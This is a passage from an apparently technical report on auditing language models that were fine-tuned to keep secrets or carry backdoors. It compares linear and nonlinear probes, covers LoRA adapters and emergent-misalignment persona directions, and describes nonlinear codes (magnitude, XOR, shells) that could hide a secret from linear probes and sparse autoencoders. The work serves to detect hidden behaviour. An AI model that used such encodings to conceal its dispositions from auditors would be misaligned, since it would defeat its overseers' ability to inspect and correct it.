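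Nonlinear probes often do no better than linear ones. *Refit the Probe* (2026) examined small models trained on synthetic sequences. In one transformer layer, a linear probe scored only 56.0 per cent and a small neural network scored 52.5, so the linear probe's poor result was not due to its linearity.

A powerful probe can mislead by memorising its training examples, by exploiting how common each label is, or by working out the answer itself. To measure the first two effects, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced *control tasks* in 2019, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the formula for the difference, called selectivity:

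$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real labels}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random labels}}$$

For example, *Cosine Misleads* (2026) used multiple-choice questions about images. It assigned each question a random answer from A to D and retrained the probe on these fixed answers. At the point where the model produces its answer, selectivity (the probe's accuracy on the real answers minus its accuracy on the random ones) was above 25 percentage points, so the probe's success there did not come from its capacity alone.

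A control task, which trains the probe on random labels, will not catch a probe that works out the answer itself, for example by decoding a Base64 string. Random labels follow no rule, so the probe will do badly on them, and its selectivity will be high even though the model did none of the decoding. Running the same probe on the original model's activations is a better check, because a probe that does the decoding itself should succeed on both models.

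Another safeguard is to limit what the nonlinear probe can compute. Lee and Kondor start from the fact that if two models give identical outputs, then under mild conditions their last-layer activations can differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. A family of probes should be able to read the same information from either model's activations. They prove that if a family meets this requirement and is also a linear space with a finite number of coefficients, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are degree 1 and quadratic probes are degree 2, so researchers can raise the degree one step at a time and see where the information becomes readable.

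The number of coefficients grows quickly. On Gemma 2 9B's activations, a linear probe has 3,585 and a full quadratic probe has about 6.4 million. Lee and Kondor therefore also use a much smaller quadratic probe, which multiplies two weighted sums and adds a third:

$$f(h) = \alpha\,(v_1^\top h + b_1)(v_2^\top h + b_2) + w^\top h + c$$

This takes fewer than 11,000 coefficients. On a task that requires comparing two words in a sentence, such probes beat linear ones by 17 to 20 AUC points across several sizes of the Pythia language model.

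The symmetry argument is exact only at the last layer, but tools often read secrets best in earlier layers. A quadratic probe can also fail on a more complicated encoding. For example, it would do no better than chance if the secret depended on the product of three independent values, each +1 or −1.

### Five banned ingredients

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) made this comparison on models with an implanted rule. Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned with rank-8 LoRA to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. Some models learned from recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients, and others through reinforcement learning that rewarded recipes without them. No training prompt mentioned the rule. The trained models left out all five ingredients for about 90 per cent of test dishes, compared with 4 per cent for the original model.

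Agarwal then used a linear probe and a small neural network to predict, from the activation at the last token of a recipe request, which of the five ingredients would be missing from the recipe. Always guessing the more common answer for each ingredient would be right 77.4 per cent of the time.

| Layer | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| 16 | 79.4% | 82.6% |
| 24 | 81.6% | 83.8% |
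| 32 | 68.4% | 78.4% |

At layer 8, neither probe learned anything about individual dishes. At the other three layers, the neural network did better than the linear probe, which might suggest some nonlinear storage, but the test covered only 100 dishes and one training run. The 2.2-point gap at layer 24 amounts to 11 predictions out of 500. The large gap at layer 32 arises mostly because the linear probe did worse than the base rate. A linear probe can match the base rate by ignoring the activation, so this one had probably overfitted to its 900 training dishes.

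The probes may have detected the cuisine rather than the rule. Agarwal points out that a recipe can lack soy sauce because the model avoids it or because the dish never contains it. Almost all the improvement over the base rate came from soy sauce and sugar, whose use varies most between cuisines. A rule that applied equally to every dish would already be reflected in the base rate, so detecting it would not help the probes beat that rate.

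It is also unclear how well the probed model had learned the rule. It left out garlic only 19 per cent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with omitting all five ingredients from 90 per cent of dishes. Agarwal does not identify which trained model the probes read. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether fine-tuning stored the rule linearly.

### Answers that only a nonlinear probe could read

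Nadaf's study is larger, but it used ordinary models and tasks, with no implanted secrets. It tested six models on 12 tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or first letter, for a total of 72 model-task pairs. Nadaf counted an answer as readable if it was among a tool's ten highest-scoring tokens in more than 10 per cent of examples. The neural-network probes also had to beat a control task by at least 5 percentage points.

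The logit lens could read the answers for 61 pairs, and a version that rescales and shifts each coordinate added one. Neural-network probes could read five that the logit lens could not, and no tool could read the remaining five. (The first-letter task on one Llama model appears both as the pair added by the rescaled lens and among the neural network's five, so the number readable only by a nonlinear probe may be four.)

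Nadaf concludes that the models encoded those five answers nonlinearly, but the neural networks that read them were both nonlinear and trained on the correct answers. The logit lens had no such training, and its rescaled version learned only to imitate the last layer. Without a linear probe trained on the same answers, we can't rule out that the models encoded the five linearly, in directions neither lens reads. In the clearest case, the first-letter task on a Gemma model, the logit lens succeeded 8 per cent of the time and the neural network 91 per cent, with 35 per cent on the control task, but a trained linear probe might have done as well as the neural network.

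The five pairs that no tool could read are also weak evidence of a hidden code. Three involve naming an object's colour, and there are so few common colours that a probe can usually include the right one in its top ten without using the activation. The probe scored at least as high on the control task as on the real one. This comparison correctly ruled out counting its right answers as successes, but the test could hardly have detected a real signal either.

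In one of the three cases, the answer may not have been active. All the tools read activations from prompts without worked examples, so the model might not have been doing the task. When Nadaf added the function vector for naming colours to the Mistral model, the logit lens's success rate rose from 1 to 92 per cent. In the Llama and Gemma models, function vectors changed the answers but barely changed the logit lens's readings for the unreadable tasks, so inactivity does not explain every failure.

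### What a successful linear probe shows

Because even a wide random network can pass a linear probe's test, Kutluozen and colleagues proposed three further tests in October 2026. One reverses the probe, predicting the activation $f(x)$ from the information $z(x)$ and measuring how much of the activation's variation this explains:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - W z(x) - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E} f \rVert^2}$$

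Another test checks whether the directions along which activations vary most are linear functions of the information. The third is to train a probe in one setting and try it in another, such as the same scenes drawn in a different style. Low scores rule out the strong claim that the information dominates the activations in linear form, though the claim can still be false when scores are high.

An auditor doesn't need a claim that strong. A language model's activations also encode grammar, topic and formatting, so a readable direction for "gold" could still explain very little of their variation. Of the three, the change of setting is the most useful for auditing, because a probe that works on only one kind of request may have learned something about the request rather than the secret.

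Because so much is linearly readable even in a random, untrained network, it would be notable if a well-trained linear probe missed a secret that a restricted nonlinear probe could read.

### Has anyone compared the probes on secret-keeping models?

No one appears to have published a matched comparison of linear and nonlinear probes on the secret-keeping models. Cywiński and colleagues did not train either kind of probe. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* comes closer because it trains linear probes on the activations of Taboo-style models.

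Balasubramanian and Feizi report that an agent with only linear tools matched or beat both SAEs and activation oracles at eliciting secrets, although the oracle was ahead on the Taboo models. Comparisons like this one and those in *Activation Oracles* are weak evidence at best about how a secret is stored, because the tools differ in too many other ways.

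## Why would ordinary fine-tuning store a secret in linear form?

Without a matched comparison of probes, the case for linear storage in secret-keeping models rests partly on how models and fine-tuning work. The best reason to expect linear storage is that a model usually has a direction for the secret already, and strengthening that direction is probably easier than learning a new encoding. The design of transformers and the algebra of LoRA also favour linear storage, though neither rules out nonlinear storage.

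### What the later layers need

A model scores each possible next word with a weighted sum of the values in its last activation. If fine-tuning makes a "gold" model more likely to write "medal", it must move that activation in a direction that raises the score for "medal" relative to other words. Attention is also partly linear, because once the weight one token gives another has been computed, the information copied between them is a linear function of the other token's activation.

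*Why Linear Interpretability Works*, the February 2026 paper cited earlier for its account of the logit lens, turns this observation into a theorem. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* assumes that each layer adds its output to the residual stream, that attention copies information linearly, that every token position uses the same weights, and that the output scores are weighted sums. The theorem covers "communicable" features, meaning those that recur in different contexts and that a linear readout can recover. For a readout matrix $W$ and a feature $f$, some fixed vector $\phi$ then gives

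$$o_f(c) = \phi^\top W h(c) = w_f^\top h(c), \qquad w_f = W^\top \phi$$

where $h(c)$ is the activation in context $c$ and $o_f(c)$ is the value read out. Two contexts that need the same value must have activations that agree along $w_f$, but the activations can differ in any direction at right angles to it. Whatever the readout uses therefore lies in the same place in every context.

A feature counts as communicable only if a linear readout recovers it, so the theorem assumes linear decodability. It shows that such information has a stable location, but not that a secret must be linearly decodable. In the guessing game, the output matrix has to read out hint words such as "medal", not the secret word "gold". A model could therefore hold "gold" in a nonlinear code in its middle layers and let later layers turn it into scores for hint words.

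Later layers can do this because each contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that takes weighted sums and passes them through a nonlinear function. In an experiment from the same paper, a two-layer transformer was trained to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output. The model got about 95 per cent of new problems right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20 per cent and guessing would get roughly 1 per cent. The linear probe also succeeded in some runs, exactly those in which the model arranged the numbers in a circle. The transformer could therefore learn either a linear or a nonlinear form when an MLP read its activations.

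Both kinds of reader can still use a secret stored in a language model's middle layers. The architectural argument is therefore strongest near the output, where Taboo models also seem to suppress the secret word. The paper excludes information that controls where the model attends, because the model computes attention scores by multiplying activations together.

A second part of the argument concerns space. Gemma 2 9B has about 70 times as many vocabulary tokens as an activation has coordinates, so its words cannot all have separate directions at right angles to one another. The paper argues that the efficient solution is to build each word's row of the output matrix from shared features:

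$$w_t = \sum_{f} \alpha_{t,f}\, d_f$$

Here $d_f$ is the direction for feature $f$, and $\alpha_{t,f}$ is how much of that direction word $t$ contains. If "medal", "bullion" and "ring" share a component related to gold, adding that one direction raises all three scores at once, so fine-tuning on hints needs only a very small change.

### What a LoRA adapter adds

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method that trained most of the secret-keeping models. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, the adapted layer computes

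$$h = Wx + BAx$$

Training keeps $W$ fixed and adjusts only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts at zero, so the model begins with its original behaviour. For any input $x$, the added term $BAx$ is a linear combination of the columns of $B$, so a rank-8 adapter can change that layer's output along only eight directions.

At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a^\top$, so the added term is $(a^\top x)\,b$. The row determines how much of $b$ is added for each input, while the direction is set by $b$ itself. The table compares two possible rows, using $b = (0, 2, -1)$ and three inputs with the same first coordinate.

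| Input $x$ | Added with $a = (0.5, 0.1, 0)$ | Added with $a = (0, 0, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 3) | 2.1 × b = (0, 4.2, −2.1) | 3 × b = (0, 6, −3) |
| (4, −1, 0) | 1.9 × b = (0, 3.8, −1.9) | 0 × b = (0, 0, 0) |
| (4, 0, −5) | 2.0 × b = (0, 4, −2) | −5 × b = (0, −10, 5) |

With $a = (0.5, 0.1, 0)$, the coefficient barely changes, so the adapter in effect adds the fixed vector (0, 4, −2) to everything. Adding a fixed vector is the same as changing the layer's bias, the constant it adds to its output, as *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out for steering vectors generally. With $a = (0, 0, 1)$, the change stays on the same line, but its size and sign depend on the input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image and video models, describes a rank-1 adapter as a steering vector whose weight depends on the input.

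Whether an adapter's coefficient is constant or varies with the input depends on the training data. If every example requires the same change, a constant coefficient is enough. This is consistent with the fixed activation differences seen after narrow training. Training on more varied skills produces adapters that activate more selectively. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) found that adapters trained for reasoning were more likely than ordinary MLP neurons to be active on answers, problem instructions and mathematical symbols.

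At higher ranks, the individual columns of $B$ lose their meaning. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) notes that for any invertible matrix $M$,

$$BA = (BM^{-1})(MA)$$

so many different pairs of matrices give exactly the same model. The adapter fixes a small space of directions but no particular direction within it. An auditor who read the columns one by one could find nothing recognisable, even if some combination of them pointed straight at "gold".

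LoRA's low rank is unlikely to be the whole reason that implanted behaviour is readable. *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposed that the main directions of a weight change encode what fine-tuning added. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested a version of this idea on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. They extracted the main directions from fine-tuned copies of a small Qwen model, mapped them to the last layer with a fixed linear map, and ranked the vocabulary against them. A word naming the planted behaviour reached the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Their tests included LoRA and full fine-tuning, which can change every weight.

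The researchers knew which word to look for, so the score measures how close the directions lay to that word, not whether an auditor would have noticed it. They also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, and comparison with these controls showed that two results were not evidence of a backdoor. In one, refusal words had seemed to reveal a LoRA backdoor. In the other, a related method for finding the trigger had ranked it first or second for some backdoors.

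### How adapters at several layers could build a nonlinear code

The algebra above describes one matrix. When that matrix writes straight into the residual stream, the adapter's directions are directions there. But researchers often put adapters on matrices inside the MLP too, where a nonlinear step follows. In most current models the MLP has the form

$$G(h) = W_d\big(\varphi(W_g h) \odot W_u h\big)$$

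where $\varphi$ is the nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that small changes to these matrices shift the layer's output by an amount approximately proportional to the changes, with an error that shrinks with their square. The shift still depends on the input, and not necessarily linearly, so the result does not mean that fine-tuning adds a fixed vector. In their experiments, however, small trained modules that altered the activation after each transformer block came within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of full fine-tuning's accuracy on average, and the researchers report that linear modules were sufficient.

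Even linear changes can produce a nonlinear code when the model applies them at several layers. Suppose the secret is a single bit $y$, either +1 or −1, and another quantity $z$ is also +1 or −1 but varies from prompt to prompt. An adapter at one layer writes $y$ and $z$ along two directions. In the next layer's MLP, two neurons can then compute

$$\varphi(z)\,y - \varphi(-z)\,y = zy$$

which holds exactly for the usual choices of $\varphi$. If later adapters keep $z$ and $zy$ but cancel $y$, the secret is $+1$ whenever the two remaining numbers agree. When $z$ is equally likely to take either value, reading the secret is the same equality test that defeated Lee and Kondor's linear probe.

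Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, proved a much more general result. For ordinary fully connected networks, under a mild assumption, LoRA can turn a model into an exact copy of any smaller network if

$$\text{rank} \ge \text{width of the model} \times \frac{\text{depth of the smaller network}}{\text{depth of the model}}$$

A rank-50 update could make a model 1,000 units wide and 40 layers deep copy a two-layer network. For transformers, the guarantee that one model can be turned into another of the same size requires a rank of half the activation's length, or 1,792 for Gemma 2 9B. The Taboo models used only rank 8, but the guarantee covers every possible target, and encoding one word requires a far lower rank.

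So LoRA permits a nonlinear code, but ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce one because nothing in the training rewards it. In the example above, the model could have used $y$ directly to write its hints. Multiplying $y$ by $z$ and cancelling the original would take extra computation at three layers without improving the hints.

### Fixed vectors in out-of-context learning

The closest experimental support comes from models that, like the Taboo models, had to infer something their training data never stated. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on several such tasks. In one, the model was trained to always choose the risky option, or always the safe one, without either being labelled, and later had to describe its attitude to risk. In another, it learned the distances and directions to other places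 from a city given only a code name, and had to identify the city. In a third, it saw only the inputs and outputs of a numerical function and had to describe the function.

The researchers trained a rank-64 adapter on a single layer and recorded the vector it added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of the 780 pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so the vectors lay roughly along a single line, even though the adapter could have used up to 64 independent directions.

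Because the researchers took absolute values, the adapter could still have added different amounts, or even amounts with opposite signs, on different tokens. So they tested whether one fixed vector was enough. A vector extracted from the adapter reproduced some of what the model had learned, though less reliably than the adapter itself. Vectors trained from scratch matched or beat LoRA on all the tasks except those with a backdoor. For the risk task, they added the vector only at the last token before the answer, and for the cities and functions tasks, only at the code name.

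The logit lens produced readable words for only some of these vectors. For the vector from a safety-trained model, the top ten words included "cautious", "lowering" and Chinese and Kannada words for reducing, along with "clarinet". The vector for Tokyo gave fragments such as "teger" and "URI". Both vectors were fixed directions, so the Tokyo result shows a limitation of the logit lens rather than nonlinear storage.

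The researchers suggest that the original model already represents the concept and that training finds a vector that activates it. Their measurements complicate this explanation, because the trained vectors pointed in very different directions from the obvious vector for a code-named function. That obvious vector is the model's usual activation for the function minus its activation for the code name. Retraining from another random start gave different vectors again. Later layers may convert many different vectors into the same concept. If so, a secret could be linear and reuse a concept the model already represents, but lie along a direction no one would think to check.

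A fixed vector learned in training can also have effects that depend on the prompt. In the backdoor task, the model had to act riskily only when a trigger was present, and adding the same vector at the last token of every prompt achieved this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. The vector seems to work partly through attention, because the trigger stopped working when the researchers restored the original attention queries (the vectors that determine which tokens a token draws information from) at that token throughout the network.

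### Directions that existed before fine-tuning

Better evidence for reuse comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code or dangerous medical advice, starts giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. These models show how fine-tuning implants a disposition, but since none of them learned to keep a secret or deny anything, they don't show whether training a model to conceal a disposition would change how it is stored.

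Wang et al. (2025) at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the directions responsible for emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from the model's pre-training text, then compared the latents' activations before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. From the 1,000 latents whose activations had increased most, they chose the ten that best controlled misalignment when used to steer the model. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" latent, was most active on speech by morally questionable characters.

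Adding this direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model examined from every aligned one. Its activity also rose when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. In tests on mixed data, misalignment appeared only when the bad share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. An SAE can find only directions, so the search could not have found a nonlinear code, but the steering results show that this direction influenced the behaviour.

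Different kinds of bad data also seem to move a model in similar directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Soligo and colleagues in which models trained on different narrow datasets had misalignment directions with cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. By Nadaf's account, removing one such direction at every layer cut a model's misaligned answers from 17 per cent to 0.25 per cent, and removing the same direction from two models trained on other data eliminated 90 and 78 per cent of their misaligned answers. All these models began from the same checkpoint, so fine-tuning could use the same existing directions in each.

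Soligo and colleagues found their direction by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. To test whether the structure existed before fine-tuning, Nadaf started with an unmodified 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model read the same answers after a description of a reckless speaker and after a description of a cautious one. The differences in activation gave four main directions for each of four subjects, and these overlapped heavily across subjects. Nadaf chose the shared directions before fine-tuning and then intervened on them.

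| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Remove the directions throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Remove random directions throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| Add the directions to the original model, at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

Three separately fine-tuned models also shifted their activations in much the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random adapters. This is good evidence that fine-tuning used directions the model already had. But removing those directions during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have blocked more than broad misalignment.

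Timing also mattered. When Nadaf removed the directions after training, only 36 per cent of the misalignment disappeared. The rest may have depended on other directions, or the later intervention may have been weaker. If a secret-keeping model behaved the same way, erasing its "gold" direction could make its hints worse without erasing the secret.

Studies of weights and features show that fine-tuning also creates new directions. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA often adds dominant directions to a weight matrix that resemble none of the original ones, whereas full fine-tuning does not. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) found that the features adapters used were at about 74 degrees to the original model's features at every rank (0 would mean the same directions and 90 unrelated ones). SAEs trained on the original model reconstructed the adapters' contribution poorly.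 A secret stored along a new direction is still stored linearly, so these results weaken the expectation that ready-made tools will find it more than they weaken the case for linear storage.

### Secrets learned over many training stages

Most of this evidence comes from short fine-tuning on one kind of data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues warn that this made their audit easy. Brief training changes a model's activations little, so an SAE trained before the fine-tuning still works, and the bad behaviour is likely to be among the largest changes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* likewise predicts that training with varied data and several objectives would leave "much weaker and more distributed signals".

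*The Model Organism Lottery* gives some support to that expectation. Its researchers trained 61 small model organisms with seven techniques. Some learned the hidden behaviour after the rest of their training, and others learned it during a normal stage of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The behaviour was often harder to read when it was taught during preference training or by distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Differences in how strongly the models showed the behaviour did not fully explain why it was harder to read in some than in others.

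One possible reason is that some methods change the model less. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained models to have demographic biases in clinical reasoning and found that preference training kept them closer to the original model than supervised fine-tuning did. A smaller change may leave a fainter trace in the activations, even if that trace is perfectly linear.

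Unlike short training, long training could also split a secret across several directions. A model might learn a hidden loyalty from documents, then learn to act on it in conversation, and later while writing code. If each stage used a different direction, a probe trained on conversations could miss the loyalty in code, although a linear probe trained on code would find it. A single linear probe might still work in all three settings, but only if the directions did not interfere with one another. None of these studies followed one secret through several stages of training to see whether it splits this way.

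## What would a nonlinearly stored secret look like, and what could read it?

A model could store a secret nonlinearly in the size of a number, in whether two numbers agree, or in an activation's distance from a centre. All three encodings can give the same average activation whether the answer is yes or no, so an ordinary linear probe can fail to read them. A quadratic probe can read them if it has enough labelled examples, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reveal some of them without labels.

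No published study appears to have found such a code in a secret-keeping model. The best-measured example of one is in a small text classifier released as a puzzle in 2026 by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses.

### Storing the answer in the size of a number

Suppose one coordinate of the activation, $x$, is −1 or +1 when the answer is no and −2 or +2 when it is yes, with all four values equally likely. This is a *magnitude code* because the size of $x$, not its sign, gives the answer.

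The AUC of $x$ is the probability that a random yes has a higher value than a random no. A yes of +2 is higher than either no value and a yes of −2 is lower than both, so the AUC is 0.5. A threshold at 1.5 still gets 75 per cent of answers right, because it labels every no and half the yeses correctly. Squaring $x$ turns every no into 1 and every yes into 4, so a threshold on the square makes no mistakes.

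A linear probe trained in the usual way would miss even the 75 per cent threshold. *LEACE* (2023) proves that if both classes have the same average activation, no weighted sum achieves a lower expected loss than a constant answer, for any convex loss. This covers the logistic loss used to train most linear probes, but not a count of mistakes, which isn't convex. Here both averages are zero, so the best logistic probe ignores $x$.

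*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that when the classes have equal averages, some weighted sums can still rank them better than chance. Suppose $x$ is always 0 for "no", and for "yes" it is +1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both averages are zero, but $x$ has an AUC of 0.75. A perfectly fitted logistic probe would still have an AUC of exactly 0.5 on its training data, so an auditor should also check how well individual directions rank the examples.

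The magnitude code also needs balanced signs. If $x$ were positive in 60 per cent of both yes and no cases, its AUC would rise to 0.6.

### Exclusive-or and distance from a centre

A model can also store two bits and make the secret depend on whether they agree. This is an *exclusive-or* (XOR) code. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are each +1 or −1, and $u$ and $v$ are directions of length 1 at right angles, then

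$$h = b_1 u + b_2 v + r, \qquad y = b_1 b_2$$

where $r$ is the rest of the activation and $y$ is the secret. This is the equality test that defeated Lee and Kondor's linear probe. It is also a magnitude code seen from another angle, since $b_1 + b_2$ is +2 or −2 when the bits agree and 0 when they differ.

If a real model stored a secret as the XOR of two features, a linear probe might still be able to read it. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that models commonly contain directions for the XOR of two features. In the paper's own toy network, reading the XOR took weights of up to about 13, compared with 4 for a single feature. A probe with a strong penalty on large weights might therefore miss an XOR that a less restricted linear probe could read.

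In a *shell code*, the answer depends on distance from a centre. If $P$ picks out a few coordinates of the activation, the code could be

$$\lVert Ph \rVert = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for no} \\ 2 & \text{for yes} \end{cases}$$

with every direction equally likely. With one coordinate, this is the magnitude code again. With three, the activations lie on two spheres, one inside the other. Measured along any line through the centre, the no cases spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the yes cases from −2 to 2. The best threshold, at 1, labels every no but only a quarter of the yeses correctly.

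| Code | Best single threshold | A rule that reads it perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude, sizes 1 and 2 | 75% | Square one coordinate |
| XOR of two bits | 75% | Multiply two coordinates |
| Shells of radius 1 and 2, in three dimensions | 62.5% | Add three squares |

In all three examples, flipping the sign of every coordinate in the code leaves the answer unchanged. Any weighted sum of those coordinates is therefore as likely to score a yes example below a no example as above it, so its AUC is 0.5.

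A full quadratic probe can read all three codes because it includes every square and product. Lee and Kondor's smaller probe, which has a single product, could read the magnitude and XOR codes perfectly, but not the three-dimensional shells.

### How a sparse autoencoder responds

An SAE could reveal the magnitude code with two latents, one for each extreme:

$$a_+ = \max(0,\, x - 1.5), \qquad a_- = \max(0,\, -x - 1.5)$$

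| Answer | $x$ | $a_+$ | $a_-$ | $a_+ + a_-$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | −2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | +2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each latent detects half of the "yes" cases, and together they detect all of them. Their sum is a linear readout of the latents but not of the activation, because each latent applies a threshold before the addition. An SAE's success therefore does not show that the secret is linearly decodable, meaning that a single weighted sum of the activation's components could separate the answers.

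Training might not produce latents with such convenient thresholds. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived the optimal SAE for data that vary along a single line. It needs at most two latents, pointing in opposite directions from a central value, and gives no separate latent to a cluster of extreme values. With a weak penalty on activity, the latents for $x$ would be active on both answers, with a strength of about 1 for no and 2 for yes. An auditor could then read the secret by comparing the latents' strengths, but not by checking only which latents were active.

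SAEs trained on language models can split a line into two latents, one for each direction. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents active on more than a tenth of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Most latents active on over 30 per cent of tokens had a partner pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction. When the researchers removed the space these frequent latents covered from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, almost no frequent latents appeared, so the pairs reflect something in the activations. This does not show that the lines carry magnitude codes.

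It also matters which answer lies on the outside. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of SAE on clusters of points at different distances from a centre. They scored each latent by F1, which combines the share of a cluster's points it finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Two common designs, ReLU and JumpReLU, scored a perfect 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. Each latent in these designs is active on everything beyond a flat boundary, and no flat boundary can separate a cluster from others that surround it. The researchers' own SAE, which measures distance to learned points, scored 1 on both.

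The Gemma Scope SAEs that Cywiński and colleagues used on Taboo models are JumpReLU SAEs. If a magnitude code stored "yes" as its inner value, an auditor using one of them would have to notice that two latents had unusually low activations, which is harder than noticing that one latent is active.

A shell in several dimensions would probably involve more latents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that SAEs tend to represent curved shapes with a mixture of latents, some spanning the whole shape and others each covering a small patch, so single latents rarely show the shape. The researchers recovered known shapes from synthetic data, without using labels, by grouping latents that tended to be active together.

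### BlueDot's puzzle

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* asked entrants to find the one nonlinear feature in a classifier, explain its geometry and train a model with a stranger one. The classifier passes 384 numbers from an existing sentence encoder through a five-layer network to predict eight features of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food, a country or a person. Its accuracy is over 95 per cent. The nonlinear feature appears after the second layer, in a 64-dimensional activation.

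One solver trained a linear probe and a small neural network on each feature. For seven features, both had AUCs of at least 0.995. For "mentions a country", the linear probe scored 0.487 and the neural network 0.987.

The solver first checked whether "country" was a combination of two other features, such as "food or person, but not both". It tried 63 combinations using AND, OR and XOR, and none matched the country labels more than 51.2 per cent of the time. This ruled out a simple relationship between the labels, but the activations could still have contained an XOR code.

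The next test was whether texts mentioning a country formed a single cluster. Assigning each text to the class with the nearer average activation was right only 49.5 per cent of the time. The length of the activation vector separated the classes better, with an AUC of 0.79, and texts mentioning a country had shorter vectors. Distance from a centre seemed to matter, but more in some directions than in others.

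To find those directions, the solver reduced each activation to the eight directions along which the activations varied most and fitted a quadratic probe:

$$s(z) = z^\top A z + w^\top z + b, \qquad z^\top A z = \sum_i \lambda_i (q_i^\top z)^2$$

Here $z$ holds the eight remaining numbers, $A$ is a symmetric matrix, and $q_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvectors and eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is an axis, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly distance along that axis raises or lowers the score. The probe's AUC was 0.973.

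The largest eigenvalue by magnitude was −8.47, more than three times the next, −2.58. Because it was negative, moving away from zero in either direction along its axis made a country less likely. That axis alone gave an AUC of 0.944.

The axis was close to the one the classifier already used for "food", with a cosine similarity of 0.87 to the linear probe's food direction. The squared projection on the food direction alone predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976. The sign of the projection showed whether the text mentioned a food, and a small magnitude indicated that it mentioned a country. Food and country were almost unrelated in the data, so the classifier was not exploiting a correlation between them.

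A second solver described the code as a bullseye in a two-dimensional plane, with the country texts in the middle. One direction predicted "country" with 94.7 per cent accuracy, and the plane raised this to 97.3 per cent. To test whether the classifier used the code, the solver moved texts with a country outward, which flipped the prediction 99.2 per cent of the time, and moved the others inward, which flipped it 82.1 per cent of the time. The other seven predictions changed in about 1 per cent of cases.

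The nonlinear code lasted only one layer. Just before the second layer set its negative values to zero, a linear probe could still read "country", mainly from 53 coordinates that were negative for nearly every text. Setting them to zero erased this linear copy and left the bullseye, which the third layer turned back into a linear signal. A linear probe on a neighbouring layer would therefore have found the feature. In a transformer, an earlier linear copy would also remain in the residual stream unless a later layer cancelled it.

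Unlike an auditor, the solvers had labelled examples of all eight features and knew that one was nonlinear.

### Extending the codes to words

The idea of storing information in size draws on work with recurrent networks, which update a single state vector as they read a sequence. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained such networks to repeat up to nine random symbols. The smallest ones used roughly the code

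$$h \approx \sum_j s_j\, e_{i_j}$$

where $e_{i_j}$ is the direction for the symbol at position $j$ and $s_j$ is a scale that depends on the position. The researchers called these layered codes "onion representations".

They tested the code by replacing one symbol at the appropriate scale. In networks with 64 units, this produced the intended sequence 87 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for the better of two edits that assumed linear storage. Networks with 512 or more units instead gave each position its own linear subspace. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) found that a network trained to repeat English words also rotated each sound's direction with position, so size did not fully describe its code.

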